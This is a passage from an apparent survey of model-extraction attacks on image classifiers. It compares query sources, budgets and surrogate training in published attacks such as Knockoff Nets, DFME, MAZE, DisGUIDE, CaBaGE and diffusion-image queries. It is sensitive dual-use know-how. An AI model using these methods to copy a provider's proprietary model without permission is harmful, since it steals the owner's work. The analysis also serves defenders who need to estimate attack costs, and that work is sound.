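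Suppose the attacker adds 49,500 holiday pictures to 500 good photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The transfer set is then 100 times as large, and if the number of epochs stays the same, the surrogate also takes 100 times as many optimisation steps. The extra answers should help the surrogate, and so should the wider range of inputs, which may include classes that the 500 photographs lack. But the average query is farther from the victim's task, so its answer should be less useful.

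Papers often report the combined result of all these changes. Four hypothetical runs show how to pull them apart:

| Run | Good images | Filler | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Mixed | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Filler only | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Large | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The mixed run will probably beat the small one, but perhaps only because it has more answers. Comparing the mixed run with the filler-only run shows how much 500 good images help when the total number of queries is the same, and comparing it with the large run shows how much the attacker loses by not having more good images.

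A clean test of mixing varies only w and fixes the number of queries, the number of optimisation steps, the surrogate and its starting weights. It also repeats each run to measure chance variation. Even then, coverage and closeness to the task change together as w falls. Separating their effects takes at least two kinds of filler, such as other people's photographs of the same ten classes and photographs of unrelated things.

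Very few studies come near this standard. In their table of 44 attack papers, Oliynyk and colleagues mark only two as training a surrogate on a combination of different kinds of data. The count may be a little low, because they list any attack that uses even a small amount of original data as requiring original data. An attack that combines sources also may not measure what the combination contributes. Mixing can also go unnoticed when a single named dataset contains several sources. CINIC-10, for example, combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images, so an attacker who draws from all of it is already mixing sources.

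### Filling up a small supply of good images

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* comes closest to a clean test. It fixes the total number of queries and varies the percentage that is in-distribution. For a CIFAR-10 victim model, the other queries are random images, synthetic images, or images from two other public collections, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes). The study also mixes queries at a fixed total for MNLI, a text task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

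With 1% in-distribution data, filler improved performance by up to 50%, but it added little with larger shares. The 50% is probably a difference in percentage points, because an appendix to the paper describes a rise from 26.43% to 47.24% as 20.8%, whereas the relative increase would be 79%.

The gain of up to 50 points doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the baseline sends only the in-distribution share of the query budget. When that share is 1%, the attack with filler sends 100 times as many queries. The comparison does show that an attacker who has run out of good images should use the remaining queries on filler if the good images are very scarce. It doesn't show that a mixed transfer set is better than a single-source set of the same size. Comparisons between different shares at the same total are more relevant to that question, and the paper's overall conclusion is that access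 to in-distribution data matters more than the rule for choosing queries.

The gain from filler also depends on how poorly the surrogate performs without it. A 50-point gain is possible only if the baseline scores below 50%. With 1,000 original images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 in the previous section had only 17 points of fidelity left to gain, while the SimpleNet with random starting weights had more than 50. A large benefit from filler may therefore mean that the surrogate started with too few useful learned features, which free pre-trained weights might have supplied without any queries.

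### How the victim behaves outside its task

The surrogate can learn about the task from filler queries, which come from outside the task, only if the victim's behaviour on them is related to its behaviour on the task. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* illustrates this with a linear boundary, for which the attacker needs 2, 6 or 10 points depending on how the victim behaves outside its task.

A simple construction gives the same counts. Let each input be a point (x, y), and let all task inputs lie in the square where x and y are between −1 and 1. Inside the square, the victim answers "yes" above the line y = x and "no" below it. Two points are enough to determine a straight line, so the number needed for the whole boundary depends on how it continues outside the square:

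- If the boundary stays straight everywhere, any 2 points on it are enough, however far they are from the square. Filler is then as good as task data.
- If the boundary turns flat where it leaves the square, following y = 1 on the right and y = −1 on the left, it has three straight pieces. At two points each, the attacker needs 6.
- If it bends once more on each side, it has five pieces, and the attacker needs 10.

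Suppose the boundary turns flat and the attacker finds two points on it, at x = 10 and x = 20. Both have y = 1, so a surrogate that assumes a straight boundary would place it at y = 1 everywhere. It would answer "no" throughout the square and agree with the victim on only half of it. Two boundary points inside the square would have given the attacker a perfect copy for the task in all three cases.

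With hard labels, the attacker also has to search for each boundary point. Each search takes about seven queries, as in the earlier threshold example, so finding 2, 6 or 10 points would take roughly 14, 42 or 70 queries.

Real image classifiers probably fall between these cases. A network passes every input through the same weights, so its outputs for holiday pictures depend on the features it uses to recognise cats and dogs. But many networks could produce similar outputs for the holiday pictures and still differ on the cats and dogs.

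### When mixing should help or hurt

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound on a two-class classifier's error on a target distribution when some of its labelled training examples come from that distribution and others from elsewhere. Applied to extraction, the theorem bounds how often the surrogate disagrees with the victim on task inputs.

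The learner minimises a weighted average of the error on the two parts of the transfer set, with weight α on the good images and 1 − α on the filler. Let D be the resulting disagreement on the task, and D* the lowest that any surrogate of the chosen kind could reach. Leaving out the error from estimating g on samples, the bound has this form, and it holds with high probability:

D ≤ D* + K · √[(α²/w + (1 − α)²/(1 − w)) / B] + 2(1 − α)(g + λ)

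The middle term is the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of answers. K is larger for more flexible surrogates, and it also grows slowly with the budget and with the confidence required. The last term is the cost of training on the wrong kind of input. It has two parts:

- g is the largest possible gap between how often two candidate surrogates disagree on filler and how often they disagree on task inputs. If two surrogates can agree on every holiday picture and disagree on half the task images, g is at least 0.5.
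- λ is the lowest total error, on task inputs plus filler, that any single surrogate could achieve.

In ordinary uses of the theorem, λ can be large because the sources follow different labelling rules. For example, two sets of annotators may disagree about whether a lukewarm film review is positive, and no model can match both. In extraction, one victim labels everything, so all the sources follow the same rule even though their inputs differ. If the surrogate is flexible enough to match the victim exactly, λ is zero. It can still be positive for a small surrogate, which may have to give up accuracy on the task to fit the victim's answers to filler.

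Labelling every point by one consistent rule does not make g zero. The victim in the square example does this, and an attacker who queries only the outside still gets half of the task wrong.

The bound also shows how the value of filler depends on w. If every example counts equally in training, α equals w, and the expression in the round brackets under the root becomes w + (1 − w), or 1. The sampling error is then K/√B, as if all the queries had been good ones. If the attacker drops the filler, α is 1 and the sampling error rises to K/√(wB), but the last term disappears. Writing M for 2(g + λ), the bound is lower with filler when

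M < (K/√B) / (√w + w)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sampling error with the full budget is 2 percentage points:

| Share of good images (w) | Sampling error without filler | Sampling error with filler | Filler lowers the bound if M is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 points | 2.0 points | 18.2 points |
| 5% | 8.9 points | 2.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |
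| 50% | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |

Even badly matched filler can help at 1%, but at 50% filler has to closely resemble the task to help. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* shows this pattern, with filler helping greatly at 1% and little at higher shares.

The attacker can also keep the filler but give it less weight. With w = 10% and M = 5 points in the same example, the sampling error and the error from mismatch add up to 6.5 points when all examples count equally, 6.3 points when the attacker drops the filler, and 5.8 points when the good images and the filler each get half of the total weight. A study that tests only equal weighting may therefore underestimate how much filler helps.

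Under this bound, an attacker with plenty of good images has no reason to mix sources. The expression in round brackets under the root is at least 1 and the mismatch penalty is never negative, so w = 1 always gives the lowest bound for a fixed budget.

The bound is a guide to the direction of the effects, not their size. For a network with 21 million weights, K is so large that the bound typically exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound also doesn't necessarily lower the error. The theorem assumes that the attacker draws the good images at random from the same distribution as the test images, which is false if, for example, the best source lacks some of the victim's classes. It also doesn't account for redundancy. Once the surrogate agrees with the victim on most good images, a well-chosen image from another source might teach it more than another random good one, so mixing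 sources could help even when good images are plentiful.

### When the best source lacks some classes

The case for adding a second source seems clearest when the first lacks some of the victim's classes. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) tested how much missing classes harm the copy. The victim sorted FashionMNIST's small greyscale clothing pictures into ten classes and returned soft labels. The attacker queried it with FashionMNIST's training images after removing one or more classes. In a harsher version, the researchers also removed every image to which the victim gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing class.

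They measured recall, which here is the share of test images from the missing classes that the surrogate labelled correctly:

| Classes missing from the queries | Recall | Recall in the harsher version |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Trousers and ankle boots | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| T-shirts, trousers and ankle boots | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| All except shirts and bags | 68.7% | 16.9% |

A surrogate trained without any pictures of ankle boots recognised 93% of them. When the attacker had only shirts and bags, the surrogate recognised more than two-thirds of the images from the other eight classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to soft labels. If the victim gives a sneaker a small probability of being an ankle boot, and a boot-like sneaker a larger one, the surrogate can learn what makes a picture look like a boot. Recall is lower with only shirts and bags because the most informative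 examples of this kind are missing.

With ten equally common classes, a surrogate that never predicts one of them loses about 10 points of accuracy. If the queries lack one class but the surrogate still reaches 92.9% recall on it, errors on that class lower accuracy by only 0.7 points. Adding a second source just to cover that class could therefore gain at most 0.7 points. With eight classes missing, the errors lower accuracy by 25 points, so a second source could help much more.

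Covering missing classes should matter more when the victim returns only hard labels. The surrogate then learns about ankle boots only from pictures that the victim labels as ankle boots, and if the attacker has no pictures of boots, the only such pictures are ones the victim has mislabeled. The researchers did not run this experiment with hard labels or add a second source to restore the missing classes, so the benefit of mixing sources is an inference from their results. Removing classes also reduces the number of queries, which may explain some of the fall in recall. Each class has 6,000 training images and the attacker sends every remaining image once, so removing eight classes cuts the total from 60,000 queries to 12,000.

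In another test, a surrogate trained on the clothing classifier's answers to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reached 66.7% accuracy on clothing, although its training included no pictures of clothes. The victim's answers to digits evidently contained some information about how it classifies clothes, but not enough for a good copy. FashionMNIST classifiers in the same paper were 88% to 91% accurate.

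### Large pools of unrelated images

Some well-known results suggest that in-distribution images are hardly necessary. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied image classifiers by querying them with unrelated pictures, and every copy achieved at least 93.7% of the original's performance. When they added pictures from the problem domain, every copy achieved at least 98.6%. They also copied Microsoft's service for recognising emotions in faces, with at least 97.3% of its performance.

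These percentages are relative to the victim's performance. If the victim's accuracy is 80%, a copy with 93.7% of its performance has an accuracy of about 75%. The 93.7% and 98.6% are the worst results across several tasks, and the worst task may not have been the same both times, so the gap between them is not necessarily the gain on any one task. The problem-domain images were added to the unrelated ones, so even a gain on a single task would reflect both more data and data closer to the problem.

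In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) compare single and pooled sources more fairly, by giving each a budget of 60,000 queries. They copied four classifiers, which distinguished 256 kinds of everyday object (Caltech256), 200 species of bird (CUBS200), 67 kinds of indoor scene (Indoor67) and five grades of diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5). The victims returned soft labels. Victims and surrogates were all ResNet-34s and started from ImageNet weights.

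The attacker drew images at random from one of three sources. One was the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, and another was 550,000 images from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The third was a pool of 2.2 million images that combined both of these with the training images of all four victims. The surrogates' accuracies were as follows:

| Task | Victim | ImageNet only | OpenImages only | Combined pool | Pool minus better single source |
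|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 76.6% | +1.2 |
| Birds | 76.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% | +0.3 |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 68.3% | −1.6 |
| Eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 48.9% | +1.2 |

Unrelated images worked well as queries here. Surrogates trained on either single source reached 81% to 96% of their victim's accuracy. Pooling the sources made little difference compared with using the better one alone, and the published table has no error bars, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

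Pooling may still be useful to an attacker who doesn't know which source is better, because it limits the loss from choosing the wrong one. Without labelled test images for the victim's task, an attacker may have no good way to find out. ImageNet scored 3.4 points lower than OpenImages for indoor scenes, and OpenImages scored 2.4 points lower than ImageNet for birds. The pool was never more than 1.6 points below the better source.

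The pool's small advantage might also come from the victims' own training images. Random draws of 60,000 from the pool's 2.2 million images would include about 640 of the object classifier's training images (1.1% of the budget) and about 160 of the bird classifier's (0.3%). Adding around 1% of excellent images to a large amount of filler was therefore associated with a gain of about one point. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* reports a gain of up to 50 points from adding a large amount of filler to 1% of good images. The two results are compatible because its baseline had very few answers, while the baseline in *Knockoff Nets* already had nearly 60,000.

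These attacks succeeded, but arguably with far more queries than an attacker with good images would need. The 60,000 queries in *Knockoff Nets* are 10 times the number of training images for the bird classifier and 1.8 times the number for the eye-disease classifier. The CIFAR-10 surrogates in the previous section never needed more queries than the victim had training images. Large numbers of unrelated queries can still be inexpensive. Orekondy and colleagues estimate that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service would cost as little as $30.

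Query images described as unrelated to the victim's task can still overlap with it. Of the 256 kinds of object, 42% share a label with an ImageNet class and 44% with one in OpenImages. For birds the overlap is 1% or less, but that figure counts only exact matches between class names, and the surrogate can still learn a lot about feathers and beaks from photographs of other birds. The eye-disease task has no overlap, and its surrogates kept the smallest share of their victim's accuracy, 81% to 82% with either single source.

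The stronger reply is that the attack relies on pre-training. Zhang and colleagues repeated it on the object classifier, using 10,000 images from the victim's own dataset. A ResNet-34 surrogate that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, almost the same as the victim's 78.4%, but with random starting weights it reached 20.1%. Even in-distribution images were not enough at this budget without pre-training, which suggests that the results in *Knockoff Nets* depended heavily on weights that the attacker obtained without querying the victim. The victims had started from ImageNet weights too, which probably made them easier to imitate.

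Without pre-training, sending more queries can still make up for using images further from the victim's task. When a ResNet-18 surrogate with random starting weights copied a more accurate object classifier, it reached 22.4% accuracy with 10,000 images from the victim's dataset and 29.7% with 100,000 images from ImageNet, a more distant source, though neither copy would be useful. For an ImageNet classifier with 84.5% accuracy, a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 18.1% with 100,000 ImageNet images and 77.8% with a million. Both ResNet-50 runs used the same source, so the gain of nearly 60 points came from the extra queries and any extra training steps that went with them.

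### Choosing the mixture from the victim's answers

An attacker can adjust w during the attack. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a method that learns which images to draw as the answers come in. It groups the images by label and arranges the labels in a tree. In the combined pool, the top level of the tree divides the images by dataset, so the method effectively adjusts the share drawn from each source.

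The method is a gradient bandit, a standard way of learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Each option has a score, and options with higher scores are more likely to be drawn. After each draw, the victim's answer produces a reward. If the reward is above the recent average, the chosen option's score rises and the others fall.

For example, two sources with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being drawn. The attacker draws from the first and gets a reward of 0.8, which is 0.3 above the recent average of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first score rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second falls by 0.15. The chance of drawing from the first source is then e^0.15 / (e^0.15 + e^−0.15), or about 57%.

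For the combined pool, the reward was the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. This favoured images with a large gap, because a confident answer suggests that the victim learned from similar images. The margin rule instead favours images with a small gap in the surrogate's probabilities. For the single sources, the researchers added rewards for variety and for images on which the surrogate disagreed with the victim. They chose the combination of rewards that performed best in each setting, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

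At 60,000 queries, accuracy changed by these amounts compared with random draws, in percentage points:

| Task | Combined pool | ImageNet only | OpenImages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | +6.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Birds | +6.4 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| Indoor scenes | +8.0 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Eye disease | −0.6 | −3.1 | +0.7 |

The method helped most with the pool, which contained the victims' own training images. For birds, it needed only 10,000 queries to match the accuracy reached with 60,000 random ones. The labels it preferred mostly matched the victim's classes, though it sometimes took the images from a richer source, such as ladders from OpenImages for the object classifier. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from raising the share of relevant images. Few real attackers would have the victim's training images in their pool, so the results for single sources are a better guide to what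 they could expect. The eye-disease victim answered every kind of picture confidently, so the reward carried little information.

The same experiments offer a rough check on the theory, because Orekondy and colleagues also trained surrogates on the victim's training images alone. These images were the best possible source, but their number was limited:

| Task | Victim's training images | Accuracy with these images only | Accuracy with 60,000 chosen from the pool | Difference |
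|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | about 6,000 | 70.3% | 74.7% | +4.4 |
| Indoor scenes | about 14,300 | 74.4% | 76.3% | +1.9 |
| Objects | about 23,300 | 82.6% | 82.7% | +0.1 |
| Eye disease | about 34,100 | 54.3% | 48.3% | −6.0 |

The larger the best source, the less the attacker gained by adding other sources, and with the largest, adding them made the attacker do worse. We would expect this order from the bound, but four tasks can't establish it. The total number of queries differs, because the surrogates in the first accuracy column had only as many queries as there were training images. The tasks also differ in how closely the rest of the pool resembles them, and eye disease has both the largest best source and the least relevant images in the rest of the pool. A better test would use a single task, keep the total at 60,000 queries and vary only how many of the victim's images the pool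 contains.

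## Extraction with generated queries

An attacker may have no pictures that resemble the victim's training data, for example because the data are rare or private. Whether unrelated pictures work instead depends on the task. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used other public collections to copy a CIFAR-10 victim that was 95.5% accurate. The surrogate reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. When the victim classified house numbers, random noise was enough for a surrogate with over 84% accuracy. In *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), a surrogate trained with noise on CIFAR-10 had 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

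For a task like CIFAR-10, an attacker without similar images needs a better source of queries than noise. The two papers independently proposed almost the same solution, which is to train a second network, the generator, to produce them. Truong and colleagues' attack is called DFME.

### How the generator works

The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker gives the image to both the victim and the surrogate and measures how much their answers differ. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce this difference and the generator to increase it. As the surrogate learns to match the victim on one kind of image, the generator shifts towards images on which they still differ. Active selection has a similar aim but can only choose among images the attacker already has.

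Write z for the random numbers, G(z) for the image, V and S for the victim's and surrogate's answers, and L for the disagreement. The two networks train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over S, max over G, of the average over z of L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))

Training the surrogate is straightforward, because the attacker knows its weights. To train the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement would change if the image changed slightly, and that depends on the victim's weights. Both attacks estimate it with more queries. They add a tiny step ε in a random direction u to an image x and query the victim again:

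slope along u ≈ [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε

If the disagreement is 2.000 for the original image and 2.003 after a step of 0.001 in a random direction, the slope is 3, so moving the image further in that direction should increase the disagreement. The attacker averages the estimates from m random directions and uses the result to adjust the generator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the generator has millions of weights, so estimating the slope for the image takes far fewer queries than for the weights.

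A very crude estimate of the gradient is enough. Truong and colleagues estimated it from a single random direction (m = 1). Their estimate was nearly perpendicular to the true gradient but always on the side where disagreement grows. When they reversed its sign at random half of the time, the surrogate's accuracy never rose above 20%.

The method needs soft labels. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the victim's top answer, so with hard labels the second query usually returns the same label and adds no information about the slope.

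### Why training length and budget are tied

In each round, the attacker trains the generator on n_G batches and the surrogate on n_S batches, with b images per batch. The generator needs m + 1 queries per image and the surrogate needs one:

queries per round = b · [n_G · (m + 1) + n_S]

DFME uses b = 256, n_G = 1, n_S = 5 and m = 1, which gives 1,792 queries per round. About 71% of them train the surrogate, and the rest are used to estimate slopes for the generator. With m = 10, the surrogate's share falls to 31%. At the original settings, 20 million queries allow about 11,200 rounds, in which the surrogate takes about 56,000 optimisation steps.

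An attacker with a fixed transfer set of 10,000 images could take the same number of steps by training for about 1,400 epochs, without sending another query. DFME uses each batch of answers only once, so every further step requires new queries, and stopping the training early saves them.

It is hard to judge during a run whether to stop early. DFME reduces the size of its optimisation steps 10%, 30% and 50% of the way through a run. In runs with m = 1 and m = 3, the surrogate first reached 85% accuracy after 10.04 and 10.02 million queries. The third reduction in a 20-million-query run comes at 10 million, so the last part of the rise in accuracy is probably due more to the smaller steps than to the additional answers. If so, an attacker who plans a 5-million-query run may do better than one who stops a 20-million-query run after 5 million.

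The attacker also has no real images on which to check the surrogate, and generated ones can greatly overstate its fidelity. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion images, a ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 queries had 95.50% fidelity to the pre-trained victim on held-out generated images but 67.10% on CIFAR-10's test images. When the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 20,000, fidelity stayed at 97.10% on the generated images but fell slightly on the real ones.

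### Published budgets on CIFAR-10

Most of the data-free attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate used between 1 and 30 million queries, or query scores of 20 to 600. Some of the budgets are their own estimates. For one attack, they could only estimate the budget from its reported cost of $360,000, which would have bought more than 300 million queries at 2023 prices. They conservatively listed the budget as more than 1 million.

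The newer attacks in the table below include DFMS-HL (Sanyal and colleagues), DisGUIDE, and the attack from *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023). DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE no longer estimate the victim's gradient. DisGUIDE trains two surrogates, and trains its generator to produce images on which their predictions differ. The attacker knows the weights of both surrogates, so training the generator takes no queries and works even when the victim returns only hard labels.

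| Attack | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, soft labels | Surrogate's accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 92.26% | 89.85% (30 million queries) | not listed |
| DFME | 95.5% | 88.1% (20 million), 89.9% (30 million) | not listed |
| DFMS-HL | 95.5% | 91.24% (8 million) | 84.51% (8 million) |
| Dual Student Networks | 95.5% | 91.34% (20 million) | 78.72% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 95.54% | 94.02% (20 million) | 87.93% (8 million) |

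At equal query budgets, hard labels lower the copy's accuracy by about 7 points with DFMS-HL and about 13 with Dual Student Networks. Beyond the first million queries, more queries still raise accuracy, but by less and less. An attack by Miura and colleagues, in which the victim also returns explanations of its answers, reached 72.1% accuracy with 1 million queries, 90.4% with 10 million and 92.3% with 20 million.

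Each attack's developers published these figures, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing some of them. Truong and colleagues did not have MAZE's code, and their reimplementation reached only 45.6% with 20 million queries. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024), Zhu, Hu and colleagues ran DFME with 20 million queries and got 40.61% against a ResNet-18 victim and 31.18% against a ResNet-34. Poorly chosen settings may explain the failures, since Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to them. Truong and colleagues also did not count the queries they spent on tuning. An outsider with a single 20-million-query run should not expect the 88.1% in the table.

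Budgets of this size are most plausible when queries are free. At the price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries mentioned earlier, 20 million queries would cost $10,000, and a provider might notice them. *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, argues that the attack is a bigger threat to models installed on users' devices, which attackers can typically query for free and without limit.

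### Training more on each answer

MAZE already stored the victim's answers so that its surrogate could train more without extra queries. In each round, the surrogate takes five training steps on new answers and ten on stored ones. This technique, called experience replay, keeps the surrogate from forgetting earlier images, and Kariyappa and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

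Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, took this further. They started from DisGUIDE and made three changes:

- Eight generators replace the single one, and each produces an eighth of every batch. If one of them keeps making similar images, the others can compensate.
- The generators produce 1,000 images for every 250 queries. The attacker sends a selection that is balanced across the surrogates' predicted classes and favours images on which the two surrogates disagree.
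- The replay memory returns equal numbers of images from each class. When it is full, it tends to discard the images that the surrogates find easiest.

The surrogates take 12 steps on stored answers for every step on new ones, so CaBaGE needs far fewer queries per step than the first attacks:

| Attack | Queries per round | Surrogate steps per round | Queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 1,792 | 5 | 358 |
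| MAZE | 2,048 | 15 | 137 |
| CaBaGE | 250 | 13 | 19 |

CaBaGE reached 89.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard-label queries, compared with 87.93% for DisGUIDE. It matched DisGUIDE's result after 6.32 million queries, about a fifth fewer.

At a small budget, all these attacks do poorly on CIFAR-10. With 250,000 hard-label queries, five times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, CaBaGE reached 26.03% and DisGUIDE 18.05% against a ResNet-34 with 93.85% accuracy. Against an AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, they reached 33.35% and 24.73%. CaBaGE did better in both cases, but none of these copies would be useful.

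Rosenthal and colleagues found that an attack called IDEAL, which had seemed to do much better at this budget, used far more queries than reported. Its published code sends several altered versions of each image and counts them as one query. On CIFAR-10 the true number was 162 times the stated one, so 250,000 reported queries were about 40 million. With the extra queries removed, IDEAL reached 20.40% against the same ResNet-34.

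Much of CaBaGE's advantage at small budgets seems to come from training longer on stored answers. DisGUIDE normally takes three of these replay steps per new batch. Rosenthal and colleagues raised this to 12 and changed nothing else. Against AlexNet victims, the copy's accuracy rose from 18.11% to 74.10% on handwritten digits (25,000 queries) and from 19.39% to 64.01% on house numbers (100,000 queries). CaBaGE's other changes together added another 10 to 12 points or so. On CIFAR-10, the extra replay added only two to four points and query selection lowered accuracy by about two, but these differences may be due to chance.

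### Images from a diffusion model

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that even an attacker without data does not need millions of queries. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates with 10,000 hard-label queries, actively selected from their Stable Diffusion images, and reached 76% to 79% fidelity to their three victim models. Against the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, the surrogate's accuracy was 78.51%, nearly the same as Dual Student Networks reached with 2,000 times as many queries.

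With 8 million queries, DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE achieved higher accuracy, by about 6 and 9 points respectively. More diffusion images did not close the gap, as the best accuracy against the same ResNet-34 was 78.91% with 20,000 queries and 78.52% with 45,000. The experiments support the claim for a copy with about 79% accuracy, but they don't show that a few more queries would produce one with 88%.

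The attack also relies heavily on outside knowledge. It used what Stable Diffusion had learned from real pictures, as well as the names of the victim's classes, from which the researchers wrote the prompts. They asked for about 30 kinds of bird and for horses of five colours, because simpler prompts produced images that were too similar. They replaced "airplane" with "plane" because "airplane" produced only aircraft in flight. An attacker who sees only numbered classes would have to work out what the numbers mean before writing such prompts. CaBaGE's hard-label attack doesn't even require the attacker to know the number of classes at the start.

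The ResNet-18 also started from ImageNet weights, an advantage over the surrogates in MAZE and CaBaGE, which started from random ones. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a SimpleNet from random weights on 10,000 randomly chosen diffusion images, and its fidelity was between 38% and 49%. That is 24 to 32 points below the ResNet-18's fidelity with the same number of random queries, though the difference in architecture may account for some of the gap.

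As with the original photographs, the victim's outputs may have added little to what labels alone would provide. The attacker already knows from the prompt what each image is supposed to show, and the pre-trained victim's label matched the prompt for 96.78% of held-out diffusion images. A surrogate trained on the prompt labels, without querying the victim, might have done nearly as well.

### Real images chosen by class name

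E3, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, queries the victim with real ImageNet pictures instead of using a generator. A language model turns every class name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for names with related meanings. The attacker adds up each ImageNet class's similarity to all the victim's classes, then draws more pictures from the classes with higher totals. This selection takes one pass and doesn't require querying the victim.

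With 100,000 soft-label queries, E3 reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the victim's 94.97%. Choosing pictures by class name added only 0.37 points over drawing ImageNet pictures at random, and 1.22 points over using CIFAR-100. Most of the result must therefore come from using real pictures and from E3's changes to how the surrogate is trained.

Zhu and colleagues call E3 data-free because the attacker has no images from the victim's own distribution. In the terms used here, it is extraction with out-of-distribution data, and ImageNet contains many cats, dogs, birds and ships. Some researchers apply the term far more strictly. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* objects even to DFMS-HL's use of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. The attacks differ greatly in what the attacker brings to them:

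| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Outside knowledge | Labels | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBaGE | image format only | hard | 250,000 | 26.03% |
| CaBaGE | image format only | hard | 8 million | 89.28% |
| Diffusion images | class names, Stable Diffusion, ImageNet weights | hard | 10,000 | 78.51% |
| E3 | class names, language model, ImageNet pictures | soft | 100,000 | 94.37% |

The victims and surrogates differ between rows, but the gaps are too large for that to be the main explanation. Knowledge of what the images look like can replace millions of queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE just 100 of the victim's training images, it needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries and reached at least 97% of the victim's accuracy.

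For most everyday images, an attacker can get this knowledge from public collections, so a model owner should not assume that an attack will take millions of queries. The larger budgets matter more for victims trained on images unlike any in those collections. Attackers would most need generated queries against these victims, but the experiments here give little direct evidence of how well such queries would work, because they all used public image sets, mostly of everyday objects, digits or clothing.

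## How long to train the surrogate

In data-free extraction, longer training usually means more queries. An attacker with a fixed transfer set can train for more epochs without further queries, using only more computing time. The extra epochs help the surrogate learn more from the answers already collected. If the transfer set has no picture of a ship seen from behind, more training can improve the surrogate's guesses about such ships only by making better use of the victim's answers to other pictures.

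Some work on data-free extraction uses "epoch" differently. *Effect of parameter tuning on reducing the number of queries* (Van Veen, 2022) counts each round of new queries as an epoch, so 50 epochs use 125,000 queries.

### Epochs and optimisation steps

As noted earlier, an epoch has more optimisation steps when the transfer set is larger:

steps = epochs × B / batch size

Suppose an attacker uses batches of 100 and trains for 20 epochs. With 1,000 queries, training takes 20 × 1,000 / 100 = 200 steps, and with 45,000 queries it takes 9,000. To take 9,000 steps on the smaller transfer set, the attacker would have to train for 900 epochs.

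If every budget gets the same number of epochs, the budget curve mixes the effect of more queries with the effect of longer training. A surrogate trained on 45,000 answers gets more information about the victim than one trained on 1,000, but it also trains for 45 times as many steps. If 200 steps are too few at the smaller budget, part of the rise in the curve comes from training time, and an attacker could get that part by training longer, without sending another query. The problem is probably worst for surrogates with random starting weights, which need many steps before they classify inputs well.

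To separate the two effects, a study would train a surrogate for every combination of several budgets and several epoch counts. With batches of 100, such a grid might have these numbers of steps:

| Epochs | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 180 | 1,800 | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| 900 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 405,000 |

Each row shows how the score changes with the query budget at a fixed number of epochs. Each column shows the effect of longer training on the same set of answers. The three cells with 9,000 steps allow the budgets to be compared at equal amounts of training. For a model owner, the best score in each column matters most, because a competent attacker would choose a training length to suit the budget.

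Every cell needs its own run, because training programs commonly shrink the steps towards the end, as DFME does.

### Longer training in extraction experiments

Such grids seem rare. None of the extraction papers cited so far contains one, though a few vary the amount of training at a single budget. The largest effect is in the CaBaGE experiments described earlier, where extra training on stored answers helped far more with handwritten digits than with CIFAR-10.

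Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogates for many epochs while hardly reducing the step size. This would normally cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples ever more closely but gets worse on new ones. They report that accuracy on test images kept improving instead, but they don't show the curve, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Their victims returned soft labels and most of their surrogates started from random weights, both of which should favour long training.

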